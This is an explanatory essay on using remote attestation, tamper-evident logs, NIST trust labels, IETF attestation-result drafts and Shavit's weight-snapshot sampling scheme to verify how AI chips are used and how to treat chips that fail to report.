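# Remote attestation and AI chips that do not report their use

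## How a chip attests to its state, and what a missing report can mean

In remote attestation, a device sends signed statements about its identity and state to a distant party, which checks them. The procedure comes from computer security. A bank can use it to refuse transactions with a server in an unknown state, and a company can use it to keep laptops with altered firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) off its network. Researchers and legislators have since proposed using it to monitor the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models.

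Interest in these chips comes from the regulation of computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Officials have few ways to check the facts these rules depend on. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the UK and found that all of them rely on self-reported computing figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

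The monitoring proposals would have chips, or the servers around them, report how they are used. Someone then has to decide how to treat a non-reporting device, one that should have sent evidence or logs but has not, for whatever reason. That decision depends on what attestation can establish when it works.

### One attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334, an informational document that nobody is required to follow.

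The device being checked is the attester. It produces evidence, which consists of signed but unverified statements about itself. A verifier checks the evidence and issues a verdict, and a relying party acts on the verdict, for example by granting or refusing access. The manufacturer usually fills two supporting roles. It is the endorser, which vouches for the device's ability to sign honestly, and the reference value provider, which supplies known-good measurements of firmware and configuration, called reference values, for the verifier to compare with the evidence. One organisation can fill several roles, so a cloud company can be both verifier and relying party for its own machines.

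For an AI chip, a single round runs as follows.

1. The verifier generates an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip measures its firmware. It computes a hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the original.
3. The chip puts the measurements and the nonce into one message and signs it with its device key, a secret key that the maker built into the chip and certified.
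4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, compares the measurements with the reference values, and issues a verdict.
5. The relying party acts. It might admit the machine to a network, release a decryption key, or refuse.

The procedure on real chips has more steps than this outline. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip), describes it in detail. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the evidence. The fused key signs a certificate for the second key, which ties the evidence to a particular physical chip. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root certificate. It uses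 its own stored copy of the root, in case the driver on the server has supplied a false one, and asks an online Nvidia service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then requests the report, which holds 64 measurement records, and compares them with reference values in signed files from another Nvidia service. If it finds a single mismatch, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

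The nonce stops an operator from replaying a good report saved last month, because that report carries the old number. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the verifier asked, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that the chip may have collected the values long before, for instance at start-up. A firmware measurement therefore describes the chip only at the moment the measurement was taken. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how parties to an agreement could check each other's AI development, lists ways to cover the time between measurements. They include queries at random times that demand a very fast answer, and a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware.

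A GPU normally communicates with the outside world through its host server. The host can therefore block or delay the attestation evidence, but it cannot alter the evidence without invalidating the signature. Much of the trouble with missing reports arises because the cryptography protects a report's content but does not ensure its delivery.

### Identity, integrity and use

A chip could report three kinds of fact about itself, and a valid signature supports them to very different degrees.

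A chip's identity is the easiest thing to verify. If the signature matches a certificate that the maker issued for one device, the answer came from something that holds that device's key. Firmware integrity comes next, and is checked by comparing measurements with reference values. Neither check shows how many hours the chip was active, how many operations it performed or which model it trained, because the same approved firmware can run a weather simulation or a large training job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the attestation tools on the market, which verify provenance and isolation but don't show how anyone uses the hardware.

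A chip can include usage figures in its evidence, since RFC 9334 expressly allows telemetry, meaning operating data such as power, temperature and utilisation. But the chip may sign a false figure if it relies on other software to supply it. Suppose software on the host server reads the chip's utilisation as 90 per cent, but someone has modified that software to send the chip a figure of 4 per cent for signing. The signature and certificate would be valid and the firmware would match its reference values, even though the usage figure was false. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes the general point in its discussion of signing modules that correctly processing a corrupted input still produces an untrustworthy output. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many ordinary computers,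 which depends on another component to supply facts about the machine.

A usage figure deserves the same confidence as a firmware measurement only if the chip also measures the component that does the counting, and the counts reach the signing key without passing through software that the operator controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* sketches such a design, in which the chip has meters for clock cycles or another indicator of activity. Ideally, the chip takes the readings inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read or change. The chip generates its own key pair, shares the public key before measurement starts, and signs the readings with the private key.

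Chips on sale do not work this way. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power, but Ansari notes that Nvidia designed them for debugging and that firmware interfaces expose them. Monfared and colleagues write that a host with sufficient privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log. Ansari lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to build it, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. A successful attestation therefore does not currently show that a chip's usage report is true, because the hardware needed for that does not exist.

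### How a log can reveal a gap

If the meter exists and its counts are accurate, the chip can keep a log of its use. A log raises a problem that a single attestation does not, because an operator can hide activity by leaving out an entry instead of forging one.

Designers have three tools against omission. One is a monotonic counter, a stored number that can rise and never fall, and that keeps its value when the power goes off. Another is the hash chain, in which every entry carries a hash of the entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, a study of audit records for AI agents, writes the link as a formula, which in slightly simplified form is

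hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ is its hash, the double bar means joining two pieces end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀. Each hash is computed from the one before, so changing an early entry changes every later hash. The remaining tool is a schedule of times by which the verifier expects the chip to check in.

For example, a chip might write and sign one log entry a day. Each entry holds its number, the hours the chip was active that day, the total active hours since the first day, and the hash of the previous entry. On day 10, the operator hands over every entry except number 7.

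| Entry | Hours that day | Running total | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22 | 130 | b2d5 | 4e1b |
| 7 | missing | missing | missing | missing |
| 8 | 23 | 177 | 9c07 | 71fa |

The verifier can tell that an entry is missing because the numbering jumps from 6 to 8, and because entry 8 gives the previous entry's hash as 9c07, while the hash of entry 6 is 4e1b. The operator cannot hide the gap by renumbering entry 8 and replacing 9c07 with 4e1b. Those changes would alter the hash of entry 8 and break its link to entry 9, and the altered entry would need a new signature from the device key. The verifier can also work out part of the missing entry. The running total rose by 47 hours between entries 6 and 8, and entry 8 accounts for 23 of them, so the chip was active for 24 hours on day 7. The rest of the entry, such as a fingerprint of the model in training,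 remains unknown. If the operator later produces an entry 7, the verifier can check whether it is the original, since only the original will hash to 9c07.

Suppose the operator delivers all ten entries and then stops. The chip keeps working and writes entries 11, 12 and 13, but the operator does not send them. The verifier's log has no missing numbers, and every hash matches. It will pass any check because every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) notes of its own audit log. A chip unplugged on the evening of day 10 would have left the same ten entries. The only sign of anything unusual is that the check-in due on day 11 did not arrive.

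In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik analysed this weakness as a "truncation attack". They argued that a verifier can detect that the latest entries are missing only if it knows how many there should be, and that without a continuous connection it can know this only if the machine writes entries at a fixed rate. They considered a fixed rate wasteful because most systems log events as they happen, but the waste is trivial for a chip that writes one short line a day. The chip must also write an entry on idle days ("0 hours"), because otherwise the verifier could not tell a week without use from a week of concealed use.

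If the operator returns on day 14 with the ten old entries and says the chip was switched off, the verifier can test this by sending a new nonce and asking for the counter's current value. A signed reply of 13 proves that there are three entries the verifier has not seen. This test works only once the operator lets the chip answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a stored count of this kind, and also proposes checking the logs against the site's total capacity. If a site has 1,000 chips and the operator says they all ran without pause for 30 days, the logs should add up to 720,000 chip-hours. If they add up to 500,000, the operator has to explain the missing 220,000. This cross-check doesn't need a counter, but the verifier has to know how many chips the site has and that they were running.

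A shortened log does not prove intent either, because records can be lost without anyone deleting them. In a control experiment, Shaw deliberately crashed a database that confirmed each record before writing it safely to disk. Over five runs it lost seven confirmed records, at least one in every run, and each surviving chain still verified. Overload can cause similar losses earlier in the process. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, put existing logging systems for ordinary computers under heavy load and measured losses of between 31 and 98 per cent. An event that the logger drops before numbering it leaves no gap, so an unbroken chain shows only that nothing is missing from the middle of what the chip wrote down. Whether the chip wrote down everything it did depends on the meter.

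### Why a report goes missing

A missing check-in shows only that no valid message reached the verifier in time. At least six kinds of event can cause this.

- Refusal. The chip works and the operator has decided not to pass its reports on.
- Outage. The power, the network, the host's software or the attestation function itself has failed. The fault can also lie at the other end: Birkholz and colleagues list an unreachable verifier among the ways in which attestation fails.
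- An isolated network. Some operators cut their machines off from the internet on purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that many frontier AI developers are moving towards such air gaps to improve their security, and asks designers of reporting mechanisms to allow for them where possible.
- A powered-down or scrapped chip. It may be in storage, under repair or destroyed. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators swap them routinely.
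- Older hardware without the function. Such a chip cannot report whatever its owner wants, and the stock of chips without monitoring mechanisms grows for as long as makers ship them.
- Theft or diversion. Diversion means the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow, and whoever holds such a chip has good reason to keep it offline.

The categories overlap. A diverted chip may also be broken, and an operator on an isolated network may also prefer not to report. When a chip misses a check-in, the verifier cannot tell these cases apart, except that it can recognise older hardware in advance if it has a record of the model.

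A missed check-in deserves less suspicion when innocent causes are common. Suppose 10,000 chips should report weekly. Twenty have gone to forbidden users who keep them offline, and in any given week 2 per cent of the rest miss their check-in for ordinary reasons. About 200 lawful chips and 20 diverted ones then fail to report, so a randomly chosen missing chip has a one-in-eleven chance of being diverted. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for AI chips at this scale. Waiting helps identify diverted chips, because most outages end within days. It does much less to distinguish them from lawful chips that have been shredded or are kept behind an air gap, since those do not resume reporting either. For these cases the verifier needs evidence from outside the attestation system, such as a disposal certificate, an electricity bill or an inspector's visit.

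### Where the mark is made

In the usual applications of attestation, the device's operator wants the evidence to arrive, because the laptop needs it to join the network and the server needs it to get the decryption key. Birkholz and colleagues therefore have the relying party treat a device as non-compliant until it receives a good verdict, so a device that sends nothing is not admitted. A device that cannot show it is in a good state may get reduced access, be taken out of service or be flagged for repair.

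An AI chip in a data centre already has power and work to do, and it can run without anything from the verifier. A signature authenticates a statement the chip has made, but it cannot compel the chip to make one or the host to send it. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware-security standards, says that the verifier needs privileges to grant or withhold, and that attestations have no effect on security if they end up in a log nobody reads. Any pressure to report has to come from somewhere else, such as a contract, a law, or a second mechanism on the device. RFC 9334 describes one such mechanism, a watchdog timer that forces a reboot if fresh attestation results stop arriving. The RFC includes it as a defence against malware that holds machines hostage.

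The mark on a non-reporting device is therefore an entry in the verifier's own records, which the chip has not signed and may hold no trace of. To make the entry, the verifier needs a list of the devices it expects to report. For AI chips, this would be a chip registry, a database that links each chip's identity to its owner, expected location and reporting status. Without a registry entry for a chip, the verifier cannot record a missed check-in. The mark also depends on accurate record-keeping. It is wrong if the registry still names a former owner or if the verifier's server was down when the report was due, and the chip's cryptography cannot be used to detect the error.

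A careful entry would record only that no valid evidence was received under this device key between these two dates, and that the cause is unknown. Words such as "refused" or "diverted" add a conclusion drawn from other information, and whoever writes them should be able to defend it. Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned, and its warning is about cloud operators who judge their own machines and have engineers on site to investigate the fault. A regulator on another continent would have only the registry entry and the missed date. The regulator would have to decide as a matter of policy what to write next to them, such as a bare note or a trust label like those in guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, because the attestation protocol leaves this open.

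## NIST's guidance and the labelling of machines that give no evidence

NIST's trust labels come from a series of reports on protecting servers in cloud data centres. Michael Bartock and Murugiah Souppaya of the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote them with engineers from Intel and other companies. The general report is IR 8320, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022). Five lettered reports apply the same ideas to particular tasks, and the newest is a draft on AI workloads (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026).

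| Report | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8320A | A prototype for containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run | Final, June 2021 |
| IR 8320B | Policies for deciding where containers may run | Final, April 2022 |
| IR 8320C | Managing machine identities, such as secret cryptographic keys | Draft, April 2022 |
| IR 8320 | General techniques, including remote attestation | Final, May 2022 |
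| IR 8320D | Protecting machine identities while they are in a computer's memory | Draft, February 2023; comments until 10 April 2023 |
| IR 8320E | Protecting AI models and data in the cloud | Draft, May 2026; comments until 13 July 2026 |

When IR 8320E appeared in May 2026, NIST still listed no later version of IR 8320D than the 2023 draft.

NIST wrote IR 8320 for security engineers, administrators at cloud companies, and developers of hardware, firmware and software. None of the six reports is about AI usage logs or aims to make a regulator the verifier. They are relevant here because they show in detail what an operator can do with the result of an attestation.

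### How a server gets its trust status and asset tag

IR 8320 describes a six-step process in which the attester is a whole server and the company that runs the data centre is both verifier and relying party.

1. The operator writes a policy that lists the acceptable firmware versions and the measurements it expects from them. These are the reference values.
2. The server measures its firmware and configuration and stores the results in its Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A program on the server, called a trust agent, sends the signed measurements to an attestation service.
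3. The attestation service compares the measurements with the policy and records the server's trust status in a database.
4. The operator can also give the server an asset tag, such as "location: Frankfurt" or "department: finance". The trust agent stores a hash of the tag in the TPM. The hash then comes back in the TPM's signed reports, so the service can detect a changed tag.
5. The service copies the trust status and the tags to the orchestrator, the software that distributes work among servers. Kubernetes and OpenStack are two widely used orchestrators.
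6. Whoever submits a job lists the labels it requires, and the scheduler inside the orchestrator considers only servers that carry them.

For example, a payroll job might require a trusted server in Germany. The scheduler would reject a trusted server in Ohio and a server in Frankfurt that lacked the trusted label.

The container prototype calls for periodic audits of the server and its asset tag, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. GovCIO Media's *NIST Recommends Zero Trust Approach to Cloud Security* quotes NIST's advice to measure the server before each launch of a "container worker node", a machine that runs containers.

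As a second barrier, a customer can encrypt a job before uploading it and leave the decryption key with a key broker, a service that releases the key only when it receives proof that the server has passed attestation. If the scheduler mistakenly sends the job to a server that has not passed, that server cannot read it.

IR 8320E uses this barrier to protect an AI model. Its prototype runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, inside a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor. The virtual machine holds an encrypted model for analysing sample health data. It sends signed measurements to Intel's attestation service, receives a token, and forwards the token to the key broker. The broker compares the token with its reference values, and a separate key management system applies a second policy. If both policies allow it, the broker encrypts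 the decryption key so that only this virtual machine can use it. The procedure protects the model and the patients' data but does not record how much computing anyone did with them.

### What happens to a server that sends nothing

IR 8320 describes no separate status for a server that gives no evidence. Such a server does not receive the trusted label, so the scheduler does not assign it jobs that require the label, and the key broker lacks the proof it needs to release a key. *Policy Based Governance in Trusted Container Platform*, a post from NCCoE, the NIST centre behind the prototypes, says that the system reports "untrusted platforms" to a management dashboard. That category could include both servers that failed the check and servers that were never checked.

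Keeping sensitive jobs off servers that give no evidence is a sensible default, because the owner of a job loses little if it runs on a different machine. But a job that requires no labels can still go to such a server. A label can also stay in place after the evidence for it is out of date. Suppose a server passes attestation on Monday and stops answering the attestation service on Tuesday, but remains connected to the orchestrator. Monday's label stays in the orchestrator's database until something removes it. IR 8320 explains how the service publishes labels but sets no lifetime for them, so an operator would need its own rule for when they expire.

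The asset tag records only what the operator wrote, and attestation can show only that nobody has changed it since. If someone ships the server from Frankfurt to another country without updating the tag, the signed report will still give its location as Frankfurt.

### Four tiers of verdict

Two IETF drafts give verifiers more precise terms for their conclusions. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI; Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) sorts these conclusions into four tiers. It expresses each conclusion as a number that indicates both the tier and the reason.

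| Tier | Standard values | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 1 | The verifier makes no assertion | 0: the evidence is insufficient for a conclusion |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier vouches for this aspect of the device | 2, for hardware: it is genuine and supported |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier has a concern | 36, for configuration: elements relevant to security are unavailable to the verifier |
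| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The verifier asserts that the device is untrustworthy in this respect | 99: the evidence failed its cryptographic check |

A verifier can assign a value to each of eight aspects of a device: its identity, configuration, running programs, file system, hardware and firmware, memory protection, storage protection, and the integrity of data it takes from other systems. If more than one value fits, the verifier must choose from the worst applicable tier.

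None of the eight aspects covers usage, and the closest is the integrity of outside data. If a chip signs a utilisation figure that came from unattested software on its host, the verifier could assign the value 32, which means the data come from an unattested source. The relying party would then know to be careful with the figure, but not whether it was right.

*EAT Attestation Results* (EAR; Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed message that carries these values to the relying party. It names the verifier and gives the time of issue. It can also identify the policy that the verifier applied and include an expiry time, after which recipients must reject the message. An expiry time would solve the problem of Monday's label. EAR also includes an overall status for each device, which must be no better than the worst of that device's values.

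AR4SI and EAR are still IETF drafts, which lapse after six months unless their authors post a new version. Version 9 of AR4SI had lapsed by February 2026. Version 10, posted in May, was due to expire on 19 November. Version 4 of EAR, also from May, was due to expire on 27 November, and the IETF's status page lists it as waiting for another document it refers to.

### Why missing evidence and bad evidence need different labels

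When a signed report shows unapproved firmware, the verifier learns what was on the server at that moment. If no report arrives, the verifier has only the last good report, which may be out of date.

In some settings the difference has no practical effect. AR4SI includes a procedure in which a device carries its verdict to the relying party, which checks it again. If a signature fails this check or the verdict is too old, the relying party treats the device as having no claims in its favour. It will refuse the connection in both cases, so treating them alike does little harm.

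Using one label for both kinds of machine causes more trouble when someone has to do more than refuse them. A data centre might have 1,000 servers, of which thirty send no evidence because a network switch has failed and two have reported firmware that nobody recognises. If the dashboard marks all 32 as "untrusted", the engineers will struggle to find the two that need a security investigation. Marking all 32 as "unknown" would be worse, because the two with strange firmware would get the benefit of the doubt that the others deserve.

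Separate labels create an incentive problem. If the penalty is heavy for altered firmware and light for failing to report, an operator that has altered its firmware will choose not to report. Equal penalties would remove that advantage but would punish operators for ordinary outages. One compromise is to keep the labels separate but increase the consequences the longer a machine fails to report, so that a missed day leads to a query and a missed quarter leads to an inspection.

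The tier called "none" covers several situations. The value −1 means that the verifier malfunctioned, and 1 means that the evidence contains elements the verifier cannot evaluate. Fossati and colleagues add that "none" can also mean an aspect does not apply to the device. A relying party that sees only the tier therefore cannot tell whether to repair the verifier or question the device's owner.

The overall status can also hide missing information. In one of EAR's examples, a component has an overall status of "affirming" although the verifier has assessed only the component's identity. The verifier had no reference values for the component's software, so it left the relying party to assess that. The draft allows a relying party to request the overall status without the separate values, but recommends against it.

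The vocabulary fits a machine that sends incomplete evidence better than one that sends none. In a sample procedure in AR4SI, the verifier starts a new appraisal when a timer runs out. If it has no fresh signed evidence, it issues a result with no claims. The draft's text allows this empty result, but its data format requires at least one entry. AR4SI also requires each result to identify, beyond dispute, the device the verifier examined, and a device that sends nothing has supplied no new signature to identify it. The verifier therefore has to record the missed contact separately, for example in a chip registry.

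### Four AI servers

Suppose a company owns four AI servers and expects each to send evidence and a usage log every week. This week's results are as follows.

| Server | What arrived | AR4SI tier | Usage log | What the company could reasonably do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valid evidence, approved firmware, full log | Affirming | Complete | Give it any work and release keys to it |
| B | Valid evidence, approved firmware, no log | Affirming | Missing | Keep it on ordinary work and ask for the log |
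| C | Valid signature, unrecognised firmware | Contraindicated | Unreliable | Withhold work and keys, isolate it and investigate |
| D | Nothing | None | Missing | Send no new work, look for a fault, then inspect it |

Servers A and B get the same verdict because the standard vocabulary does not cover usage logs. The company would have to add its own claim, which EAR permits. But recipients following EAR ignore any claim they do not know, so software not updated for the new claim would still treat A and B alike. The company would need to configure its systems to require the claim. Under the evaluation Voit and colleagues suggest, a relying party admits a device only if every mandatory claim is affirming, so server B would then fail until its log arrived.

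Server B has stayed in contact, so the company can request the current value of its log counter, if it has one, and find out how many entries are missing. The company should also check whether this model of server can keep a log. Server A's log is complete, but it is only as reliable as the software that supplied its figures.

Server C's rating depends on what is wrong with its firmware. Genuine firmware with a known security flaw is rated 32, which is only a warning. Firmware that the verifier should recognise but does not is rated 97, in the contraindicated tier. A 97 is a good reason to withhold work, but it does not prove tampering, because a technician may have installed a new version before anyone updated the reference values. If server C sends a full log, the company should not rely on the log until it knows what the firmware does, since the firmware may have helped to write it.

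The company should first check whether a fault explains server D's missing evidence, including a fault in the company's own verifier. If every server in the same rack stopped reporting in the same minute, a power or network failure is likely. If only D is missing, someone can go and look at it. In the meantime, the company can move D's jobs to other machines, which would leave some hardware idle unnecessarily if D turns out to be fine.

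### What changes when the verifier does not own the chip

All the responses in the table assume that the company controls the servers' work, their keys and the building they are in. If a different company in another country owned the four servers and a regulator were the verifier, the verdicts would be the same, but the regulator could not carry out most of the responses.

The regulator cannot withhold work from server D, because the owner decides what D runs. It can withhold a decryption key only if the server needs something that the regulator or a cooperating company has encrypted. In IR 8320E, the party that wants the model protected sets the conditions for releasing the key. A company that trains its own model on its own chips holds the model, the data and any keys, so it needs no one's approval to continue. Server D could run at full capacity while the regulator's database shows no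 contact.

The regulator must put pressure on the owner instead. It might demand an explanation, impose a fine, send an inspector or refuse permission for future purchases, but only where a law, licence or contract gives it that power. These measures take longer than a scheduler's response, and mistakes have worse consequences. A data centre that wrongly distrusts its own server can restore the label in minutes, but a company that loses an export licence over a broken switch may have to appeal.

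The regulator also cannot simply adopt the labels the owner's system produces. In IR 8320, the operator writes the list of acceptable firmware. An operator that wanted to run modified firmware could add the firmware's measurements to the list, and server C would become "trusted" without changing. The regulator would need the original evidence and reference values from a source the operator does not control. EAR has an optional field for the original evidence, which a second verifier or an auditor can examine, though the draft says it should be possible to omit the field for privacy.

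Some devices may have a legitimate reason to refuse to give evidence. In *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, an individual proposal to the IETF, Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026) warn of "coercive uses" of attestation, in which a verifier extracts information that the device would not otherwise disclose. An attacker who learns a device's firmware version, for instance, knows which known flaws to try. Under their framework, each device, or a program acting for it, keeps a list of verifiers that may receive sensitive evidence, and it can refuse all others. They accept that detailed disclosure can be appropriate inside an explicit administrative boundary such as a data centre. Unless someone had added a foreign regulator to the list, the regulator would be outside that boundary, and an intact server following its privacy policy could look to it exactly like server D.

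The NIST reports offer an outside authority an audit trail. Bartock and colleagues point out that an operator can combine attestation reports with its rules for launching work and releasing keys to show that particular data and jobs were processed only on compliant machines. A regulator could use these records to check whether a hospital's files had stayed on approved servers. The records would not reveal a training run on a server that the operator had kept out of the orchestrator.

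## A 2023 proposal for logs of AI training, and tests of what chips can record

The NIST reports help the owner of a job avoid a machine it can't trust. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) considered a government that needs to check what the owner of the machines has done with them. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model that the AI company DeepMind trained in 2022. Shavit wanted to give governments high confidence that nobody was using large numbers of specialised AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules, whether from domestic law or a treaty. The scheme doesn't affect consumer devices and tries to keep developers' models, data and training settings confidential.

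### What the chip, the operator and the supply chain record

During training, the chips hold the model's weights in memory. Weights are the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and training adjusts them. In Shavit's scheme, firmware on each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights and logs a hash of it, which an inspector can retrieve later. The log holds a hash because a full copy would be very large and would expose the model. Developers split large models across many chips, so one snapshot usually covers only part of a model.

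A hash does not show whether a training run was allowed, so the operator of the data centre keeps a training transcript. This record is detailed enough to prove how a particular run produced the weights in the snapshots, including details such as the training data, the settings and the intermediate states of the model. Inspectors can test a transcript by repeating a stretch of the training from one saved state and checking that they arrive at the next. Shavit builds on "proof of learning", a 2021 idea for showing that someone carried out the training they claim, and describes checking transcripts as a new variant of that problem.

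The remaining part of the proposal is a directory of who owns each chip, backed by monitoring of the chip supply chain.

1. The inspectors draw a random sample of chips from the directory and ask the owners to produce them.
2. They examine each chip and read the hashes in its log.
3. The owner identifies the declared training run that each snapshot came from and provides the transcript.
4. The inspectors check that the transcript leads to weights with the same hash, and repeat parts of the training to test it.
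5. They compare the run in the transcript with the rules.

Suppose a chip's log holds four hashes. Three match a declared run for a translation model, and the fourth matches nothing the owner has declared. The owner then has to produce a transcript for the fourth or explain why there isn't one.

A log of weight snapshots is easier to test than a log of hours. If a chip reports 22 hours of activity, an inspector who arrives a month later cannot repeat the measurement. The inspector can still test a snapshot, because somebody has to supply a training history that ends in exactly those weights. But the inspector needs assurance that approved firmware wrote the log and that nobody has deleted entries, so the scheme depends on firmware attestation and protected storage in the chip.

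### How many chips the inspectors must check

Inspectors can't visit every chip, but a modest random sample can reveal a great deal. Let f be the share of chips on the list that took part in a hidden training run, and assume for now that an inspection always recognises such a chip. One chip drawn at random has a probability of 1 − f of being clean. If the draws are independent, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one hidden chip is therefore

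P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

and the number of checks needed to reach a chosen probability P is

n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

If f is 1 per cent, the probability that 299 checks all miss the hidden chips is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

| Share of listed chips that is hidden | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
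|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so if 1 per cent of the chips are hidden, 299 checks are enough for 10,000 chips or for a million. Small fleets need slightly fewer, because inspectors who never pick the same chip twice learn more from each check. If ten chips among 1,000 are hidden, 258 checks are enough.

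Fleet size also matters because a training run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger fleet. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre GPU when DeepMind trained the model, can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second in the number format typical of AI training. If each chip sustained 40 per cent of that rate, about 1,800 A100s could train a Chinchilla in a month. Those chips would make up 1.8 per cent of a fleet of 100,000, and inspectors would need 165 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. In a fleet of a million, inspectors would need 1,663 checks.

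An inspection can also miss a chip that took part in the run, because the chip may not have saved a snapshot at the right time. Replacing f, the hidden share, with fq in the formula above accounts for this, where q is the probability that a participating chip holds at least one snapshot of the hidden run. (Shavit's own derivation includes the rate at which chips save snapshots, and uses f for that rate.) If chips save snapshots at random moments, once every ten days on average, a chip that spends 30 days on the run will save three on average. The probability that it saves at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent, and the required sample rises only from 299 to 314, so infrequent snapshots are enough to catch long runs.

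Spreading the same work over more chips would not help the operator. If 10 per cent of the fleet did the work in three days, each chip would have only a 26 per cent chance of holding a snapshot, but there would be ten times as many chips to find. The inspectors would then need 115 checks.

### Chips that the owner does not produce

The formula assumes that the inspectors see every chip they select. Suppose they draw 299 chips from a list of 50,000, and the owner produces 290, all clean, and says that the other nine are broken, lost or scrapped. If the inspectors choose nine replacements, the check loses its value, because the owner could give the same excuse for any chip with an incriminating log. Nine out of 299 is 3 per cent, or about 1,500 chips in the whole fleet. If those were A100s, they could train a model like Chinchilla in a little over five weeks.

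Shavit would treat a refusal to produce a chip as a sign of guilt, and would have the authorities investigate if an owner reported losing large numbers of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* draws a similar rule from nuclear non-proliferation: inspectors can presume that a party that won't cooperate has broken the substantive rules, and an agreement can also make non-cooperation itself a violation. The second option is easier to defend because inspectors need to prove only that the owner did not produce the chip, not what the chip was doing.

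Both rules work best against an owner who openly refuses. An owner who claims that a chip was scrapped may be telling the truth, so the inspectors need to know how many scrapped chips to expect. If owners had scrapped 2 per cent of the listed chips without updating the directory, a sample of 299 would include about six of them. It would include nine or more by chance about 15 per cent of the time, so nine missing chips would be weak evidence of cheating. If the directory had a disposal certificate for every scrapped chip, nine missing chips without certificates would be much more suspicious.

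### Chips that are not on the list

Inspectors who sample chips from a list cannot find chips that are missing from it, however many checks they make. If a company has 50,000 listed chips and 2,000 unlisted ones in another building, the inspectors could examine all 50,000, find every log in order and still miss a hidden training run on the other 2,000. They could truthfully report that few or none of the listed chips had broken the rules, but they could not conclude that the company as a whole had followed them.

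Shavit's scheme therefore has to start when chips enter the supply chain, before they reach a data centre. The directory, a form of chip registry, lists the chips that inspectors can sample and the owner who must produce each one. The supply-chain monitoring is meant to prevent anyone from building up a large stock of untracked chips. How many missing chips a government can tolerate depends on the training run it wants to prevent. Losing a few dozen would make little difference to a rule about Chinchilla-sized models, but losing 1,800 would defeat it.

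### What today's GPUs can record

The scheme also needs a log that the operator cannot alter, and even the H100 lacks one. In their February 2026 paper, Monfared and colleagues tested a way to do without such a log. A remote party sent puzzles to the GPU and timed its responses, which should be slower if the GPU is busy with other work.

They built four kinds of puzzle and tested them on two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 and the older and much smaller T4. In most of the tests, the GPU ran a language model at the same time.

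| Puzzle | What the GPU has to do | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | T4 | A model with 7 billion weights delayed the answers more than one with 1.1 billion |
| Verifiable delay function | Perform a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result | T4 | Times were far more regular than for proof of work, and shifted when a model was running |
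| Matrix multiplication | Multiply square matrices with 32,768 rows | H100 | Larger models caused longer delays |
| Memory residency | Hash a 60-gigabyte block of random data that should be in the GPU's own memory | H100 | Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory |

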